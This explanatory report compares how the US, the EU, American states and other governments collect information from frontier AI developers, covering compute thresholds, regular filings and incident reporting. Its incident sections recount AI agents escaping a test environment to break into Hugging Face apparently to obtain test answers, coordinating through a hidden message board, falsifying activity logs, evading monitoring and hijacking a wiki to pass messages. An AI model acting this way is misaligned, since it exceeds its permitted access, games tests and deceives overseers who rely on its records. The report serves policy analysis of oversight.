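# Does the United States lag other governments in collecting information from leading AI firms?

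## The claim, and how to compare governments

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Policymakers call these companies frontier developers, though each law defines the term differently. Governments want to know what the models can do, what risks they pose, what incidents have occurred and what practices the companies follow, including how well they secure the models. Policy researchers call this knowledge a government's "visibility" into frontier AI. The European Union legally requires developers to report information, while the United Kingdom relies on agreements with them. The United States imposed a reporting duty in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and set up a voluntary system in 2026.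 Analysts disagree about whether the United States now lags other governments.

### What a developer knows that a government does not

A company learns about a model at every stage of building it. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of text. The company can track pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text and helps to forecast how strong the finished model will be. Laboratories rarely share this kind of data, as Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts ended with three unreleased Anthropic models, dating from August, September and November.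 The November model scored well above the best one on sale.

Companies also use their models internally, increasingly to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's stated starting point was that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

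Giving an outside evaluator access does not fully solve this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A government that relies on published documents will face the same commercial limit, which a confidential channel might avoid.

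Companies also learn of their AI systems' failures before governments do. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases in which companies were slow to disclose them. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. But developers do not always discover failures promptly, and a reporting rule cannot make them report what they have not yet found. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic noticed only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

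Governments know some things that companies don't, mainly about nuclear, biological and cyber threats, and much of this knowledge is classified. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear risks, which it could hardly have done alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported that government testers found weaknesses in their safeguards against misuse. So a government may sometimes learn more by examining a model than by reading what its developer writes about it.

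### Training compute and the bodies that receive information

Most laws on leading AI developers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into making a model, to decide which developers to cover. The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties above 10^25 operations. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses 10^26, ten times as many, and adds a revenue test of $500 million a year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by another Washington think tank, cited estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

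Training compute has become a worse measure of a model's strength. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the first phase of training took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute, and adding more compute to that phase reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain much of their progress from later phases and from techniques that the legal formulas often leave out. Governments also usually don't know how much compute a model took, though its developer does. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of those released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 reported. The EU has a partial remedy, since its regulator can designate a model that falls below the compute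 threshold.

Four bodies receive most of the information at issue:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to it.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The US Commerce Department's model-testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. It too works by agreement.
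- California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53.

The US government added more channels in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency invited developers to voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with them. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also began designing its own reporting process.

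### The case that the United States lags

Since January 2025 no federal law has required frontier developers to report on their models. President Biden had ordered such reports in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, but the Trump administration rescinded that order. The fullest statement of the resulting worry is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in November 2025. They called AI risk "a public problem in private hands" and observed that all information sharing from the private sector to the federal government had become voluntary, while the companies knew the most about the models.

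Egan and colleagues' argument is mostly about what happens to voluntary sharing over time. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave government testers early access, but Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government in their latest documentation. Disclosure can also hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes report users' misconduct to outsiders in tests, though later tests found similar behaviour in rival models whose makers had not disclosed it. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risk, because the results might create liability. Egan and colleagues expect these pressures to increase as models grow more dangerous.

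Others have reached similar conclusions. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, want federal legislation to require disclosure because critical information stays inside companies. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* contrasted the EU's emphasis on several independent checks with American reliance on internal or industry standards. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no federal law clearly required companies to report cases in which AI agents break out of their test environments. The Super Intelligence Force had told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, but the practices federal agencies published days later were voluntary.

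An American company can be required to give the EU a report that it does not have to give the US federal government, and if it breaks the EU's rules it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS says the EU regime also covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. People can believe that the United States lags without supporting European regulation. Egan and colleagues treat the EU as a cautionary tale about competitiveness, but they ask for stronger whistleblower protection and a plan to make information sharing mandatory if voluntary methods fail.

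### The case that Washington sees more

The opposite view compares governments by whether they can examine the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of trusted companies access to Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In May, Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, complained in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Europe had received neither institutional access nor a hands-on briefing. Her explanation was that the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market, so a company that keeps a model in a closed preview may never trigger them. Europe, she argued, has legal authority but no trusted laboratory for testing sensitive models, whereas Britain has built one.

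American officials, meanwhile, were getting access to models earlier. By the middle of 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department access before release, an arrangement that The Next Web described as voluntary and without legal basis. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a framework in which developers can offer the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Models qualify based on a classified benchmark, according to the law firm Haug Partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, stressed that the government sees the models before any other trusted partner does. In September the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged in Axios' *AI+ Government* that the EU was still working on a framework for testing before deployment.

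The United States can also impose export controls on American AI firms, which no other Western government can do. These controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its publicly available sister model, Fable, in June 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* concluded that American security concerns might now restrict European access to frontier models more than Europe's own regulation does. If so, the US government has the best access to information about these models despite having the weakest reporting law, and it has some control over what other governments can learn.

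However, Ilves was writing about European weakness and did not claim that Washington knows enough. Early access lets the government learn about the model a company has chosen to submit, but the government may still learn little about the models the company keeps for itself or about the company's security failures.

### A yardstick

The two cases answer different questions, so both can be correct. Readers can compare arrangements by asking the same six questions about each. The table does this for the American testing agreements and the EU's duty to report serious incidents.

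| Question | US pre-release testing agreements | EU duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The companies that have signed | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Does the duty bind? | No | Yes, with fines |
| What is sent? | Access to the model itself | An account of the incident |
| When? | Before release | After the event, without undue delay |
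| Can it be checked? | Government staff run their own tests | Only if the AI Office follows up and the evidence survives |
| Who receives it? | A testing centre without regulatory powers | A regulator |

Whether anyone can check a report usually gets too little attention. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) found that the American state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A government could therefore receive a report on time and have no means of testing it. Disclosure is easier to write into a statute than verification, but California's law rests on a principle that calls for both, summarised in the title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026): companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it.

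Legal power and information received also need separate entries, because a binding law can miss an incident and firms sometimes share information that no law requires. SB 53 is binding, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident that followed. OpenAI did report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the AI Office, although lawyers doubt that the attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient. UK AISI tests models by agreement, yet its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its tests of 11 frontier models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic voluntarily told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

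A government's legal powers to collect information are much easier to document than the information it has received. Statutes are public, but the American benchmark is classified and confidential submissions leave few traces. A thin public record is therefore weak evidence that a government has received little.

### Which governments, and which "United States"

Whether the United States lags depends on which governments it is compared with. The EU and the UK are the natural peers because both deal with the same American companies and they represent the two main approaches, a binding statute in the EU and a specialised testing body in the UK. South Korea and Japan also belong in the comparison, as democracies with their own national AI laws, but neither has played as large a part in supervising American developers.

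China is better treated as a contrast. Its 2023 rules require generative AI providers that detect illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But these duties serve a system of content control, and the Chinese state can direct companies with few of the legal checks that bind Western governments. Comparing the number of Chinese and American filings would therefore reveal little about what the US government could reasonably do.

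A harder question of definition is whether information held by a state government counts as information held by "the United States". *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois, the last two of which are due to take effect at the start of 2027. There is a case for counting what developers publish to comply with these laws, since federal officials can read it. But under California's law, SB 53, confidential incident reports go to a state emergency agency, which has no national security mission and no right of access to the classified knowledge needed to interpret some of the risks. Egan and colleagues make this point, and although they see sensible elements in SB 53, they regard monitoring for national security risks as a federal job. The state laws also may not last, because the federal government has opposed them and a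 December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court.

The comparison with Europe is another reason to define "the United States" as the federal government and to list the states separately. The EU's AI Office is a Union-level body, so its American counterpart is a federal agency. Under this definition, the country can have a binding duty to report, through state law, even if the federal government imposes none.

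## Regular filings to government

The United States was the first Western government to require frontier developers to report on their models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. On 26 January 2024, before the EU had adopted its AI Act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

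### The American quarterly rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to follow the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have to email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

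The questions had to cover four topics:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws, and what the company did about them
- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security

BIS was particularly interested in red-team results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

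Under the proposal, anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second would also have to report it, and the order called for each cluster's location. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A government that knows where the large clusters are can judge whether companies have reported all their large training runs. The state laws that followed lack this check because, as CSIS notes, California and New York place duties only on model developers.

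Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, BIS had to justify its questions as a study of the defence industry. It argued that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure the models were. The Act also made the answers confidential, which is one reason the public knows so little about them. BIS wrote that the survey had produced the kind of information the order required, but it did not name any companies or describe their answers. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use were below the 10^26 threshold. The government therefore probably learned more about plans and security than about finished models.

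President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not finalised the rule, so no company filed a quarterly report under it. The United States had used this early-warning system only once, through the survey.

### What developers send to the EU

The EU's system now does much of what the Commerce rule would have done, at a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before training ends because, as the Act's recitals point out, companies allocate computing power well before they use it. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold carries "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, and the Commission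 decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU.

The developer must also keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, size, training method, training data and testing, and the compute and energy used to train it. But the developer hands this over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. For information it has not requested, the AI Office depends mostly on the Code of Practice, which requires two documents.

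One is a safety and security framework. According to a legal comparison updated by METR in July 2026, the framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for what. Under the Code, the company must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

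The other is a model report, which the company must submit for each model before placing it on the EU market. It describes the model's architecture, capabilities and intended use, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and sets out the safeguards and any involvement of outside evaluators. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version straight away. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

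The Code allows developers to redact the model report only where national security law requires it. For an American developer, that is mainly US law, so the US government could have some influence over what the AI Office reads.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have all signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, but the AI Act still binds it, and it must instead show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Meta must therefore provide the same notice and documentation as its rivals, but no rule sets the form or date of its further reports.

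These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office treats the reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they are.

The largest gap in the EU's system is in its coverage of unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the model report is due only when a release approaches. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months before having to report it to the AI Office.

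### What American states receive

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) partly covers that gap. Every three months, a "large frontier developer" must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping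 control.

This internal-use summary is the only regular report that SB 53 requires companies to send to the government. Companies post the law's other regular documents, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, on their websites. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries.

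A developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" of its own, as long as it informs the state in writing. It has to send only a summary of the assessment, and the law does not list what the summary must contain, so a company could comply with a few paragraphs.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, tried to supply the missing list. The EU's Code has a similar weakness in their view: it requires a model report to describe how the company uses the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but does not specify the details. They propose four categories of information:

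- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, and what share of the company's internal computing they take up
- **Usage:** which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors
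- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour

Some of these figures would be valuable to competitors. A sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal a new project and might push rivals to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties and publishing only summaries. They also count a publicly available model as internal if the company relies on it for sensitive work such as AI research. This is sensible because releasing a model does not end the risks of using it inside the company.

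New York and Illinois have largely copied California's design. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and similar duties but requires a more detailed framework. Incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds two filings. A large developer must submit a disclosure statement each year to operate a frontier model in the state. From 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year and send a redacted copy of the audit to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published what it had to, but does not judge whether the models are safe.

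CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's Code, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk reduction. The frameworks differ much more in how companies send information to a government and in which risks they cover. The EU's list includes large-scale harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

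### China, South Korea and Britain

China's filing system is older than any of these and has a different purpose. Under rules that took effect in 2022 and 2023, a company offering a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company describes the service and its training data, and submits test results showing, among other things, that the model refuses prohibited questions. The rules cover public services within China and set no compute threshold. By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 generative AI services, far more than the number of frontier models in the world. The filings give the state a detailed picture of content controls across the industry, but a company that uses a powerful model only internally does not have to file.

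South Korea is closer to the Western pattern. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of very large AI systems, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with further conditions on how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who files on their behalf. On paper, an American developer can therefore have to submit a risk report to the South Korean ministry that no US federal department requires.

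No British statute requires a frontier developer to notify the government of a large training run, file a safety framework or report on risks from internal use. UK AISI learns about models through the access that developers agree to give it. On regular reporting, the United States is behind the EU and South Korea but not the United Kingdom.

### A worked example

Suppose a large American developer trains two models, one with 5×10^25 operations and the other with 2×10^26. It releases both in the United States, Europe and South Korea, and its staff use both for research. The company has signed the EU's Code. The table shows what it would have to submit to each government, excluding incident reports and anything an authority specifically requests.

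| Government | Model with 5×10^25 operations | Model with 2×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| US federal government, under the 2024 proposal | No notice | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days |
| EU | Notice, framework and model report | Notice, framework and model report |
| California | Nothing | Summary of internal-use risk every three months; other documents published |
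| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit |
| South Korea | Nothing | Results of risk management, if the system meets the other conditions |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Nothing |

China would receive a filing on either model only if the company offered it to the public there.

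The smaller model used five times as much compute as the EU's threshold but half as much as California's, so the EU would hold a full risk report on it, while no American authority at any level would have a right to one. For the larger model, the gap between the EU and the states narrows, and California would receive regular information about internal use that the AI Office might see only in a model report. For both models, the federal government could read what the company published and ask for more.

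### Where the thresholds fall short

The example matters because not all of the strongest models use more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's December disclosure showed that most of its 2026 models did not. The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes the later phases of training as well as the first, so it is not low because the company left out part of the training. Many of the models were "considerably" below 10^26 operations.

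Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. One commenter on backslashN's post thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than that. But most duties apply only to the company's "frontier models", which the law defines by each model's own compute. A developer can therefore leave a model just below the threshold out of its framework, its reports on new models and its summaries of internal use, however capable the model is. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

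The Commerce Department's proposal was more ambiguous on this point. A training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered the questions, but the draft defined the models BIS could ask about by their abilities and size, not compute. Once one run had exceeded the threshold, BIS could arguably have asked the company about its smaller models too. However, the explanatory text described the requirements as intended for models that met the department's technical conditions, which suggests a narrower scope. The EU, like California, applies its duties to each model, but its lower threshold and power to designate models make it harder for a strong model to avoid those duties.

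Governments also count training compute differently. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good results. It does not mention compute used to generate artificial training data with another model, which Epoch AI says legal formulas often leave out. The AI Act's recitals explicitly include it. A developer could therefore reach a higher total for the EU than for California for the same model.

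Anthropic has proposed lowering the American training-compute threshold. It supported SB 53 and called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expected the change to affect his company more than most rivals because he believed it trained its models more efficiently. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face hacking incident outside regulation. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but compute may be only part of the reason, because the law also sets a high bar for the harm or deception involved.

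David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at around 10^27 operations. The cost to small companies is a fair concern if the threshold is based on compute alone, but much less so if the law keeps a revenue test like California's, which would exempt a start-up whatever it trained. Anthropic's figures also undercut the idea that models near 10^25 operations are necessarily far from the frontier.

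A lower fixed threshold would still become outdated. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that 45 to 148 models would exceed even 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a moving threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number of filings manageable, but it could miss efficient models like Anthropic's, because one company's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone. A government that mainly wants to know what the leading companies are doing may find it simpler to identify them by revenue and research spending, then require reports on their most capable models regardless of compute. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing its law.

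A government that sets a compute threshold also has to find out who has crossed it. The EU's rules require the developer to send a notice. SB 53 does not, so California must rely on companies to recognise that the law covers their models, and on unreliable outside estimates to identify the companies that fail to do so.

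## Reports of incidents

Regular filings show a government what a company plans and expects, but governments depend on incident reports to learn when a model does something nobody intended. Legal duties to send these reports are new for general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted such duties by July 2025. California's took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

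During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Some of the companies told a government promptly and others did so late. Some incidents became known only because outsiders found them.

### The European definition and deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with the measures it is taking to correct them. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. A malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

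- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Breaking into a company's servers is not on the list, so on a strict reading it counts only if it leads to one of these harms. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding, as Fischer and Presta note. The Commission has also drafted detailed guidance on what "serious incident" means. According to the law firm Freshfields, that draft interprets Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used to screen job applicants. It does not settle what the term means under Article 55.

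The Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, including a separate one for serious cybersecurity breaches. The table, based on METR's summary, compares these deadlines with those in the American state laws.

| Rules | What has happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
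| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
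| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Under the Code, a company's first report can be incomplete. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by act legal, explains that the company must report what it knows and record what it does not. It must report a death or an infrastructure failure if it reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must explain the root cause, the chain of events and its response, and keep its records for at least five years.

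### The American state definition

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. An event qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk of the kind SB 53 defines comes about
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

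Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Apart from deception, every category requires harm to have occurred already.

A California report can also be very short. It must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to send a report. But, as LaRoche found, the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow, whereas the Code at least requires the company to explain the cause.

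California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, so federal agencies could learn of an incident from the state. The public cannot obtain the reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed, and that the office will produce its first summary of incidents in 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the reports California has received.

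### What federal agencies ask for

No federal law clearly requires a frontier developer to report an incident. The federal government began building a reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, as Hoefer recounts, three federal agencies published their voluntary practices.

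Those practices use a much wider definition than the state one. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider caused the behaviour, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in text that the agent read.

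The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These steps are closer to a proper accident investigation than anything in the state laws, but they are voluntary.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that if the federal government adopts a reporting standard, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept it as sufficient. Companies that meet the federal standard would then also meet the state's requirement. Britain relies on what companies choose to tell it.

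### Hugging Face

The best-documented incident happened during an internal OpenAI test of how well models could attack computer systems. Agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. The public record of who learned about it, and when, runs as follows:

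- **May 2026:** OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, as it later acknowledged.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It did not know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible.
- **31 July:** A Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.
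- **10 August:** Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.
- **Late August:** METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out.

The AI Office therefore received a report from OpenAI, while California had no right to one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Its account does not mention OpenAI notifying a federal agency. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by 25 August OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

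The voluntary investigation produced far more detail than SB 53 would have required. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems and about 700 had joined the attack. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the problem. The investigation therefore did not cover when OpenAI knew enough to report, which is what a regulator would most need to know to enforce a deadline.

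OpenAI's staff gave part of the answer at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, the monitoring meant to catch this behaviour had missed it. An unrelated outage, caused by unusually heavy traffic from the models, revealed it about two months later.

### Incidents that outsiders found

Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public only in September. In one, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier.

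Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported the incident. The confirmation is better evidence because it came from a named official and Euractiv mentioned the wiki only in passing. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report came "without undue delay".

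The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. In September, independent researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

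Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious case. That explanation is plausible for the RubyGems incident, where OpenAI disputed that anything harmful had happened. It is less plausible if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, since nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable damage. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster and has published further cases.

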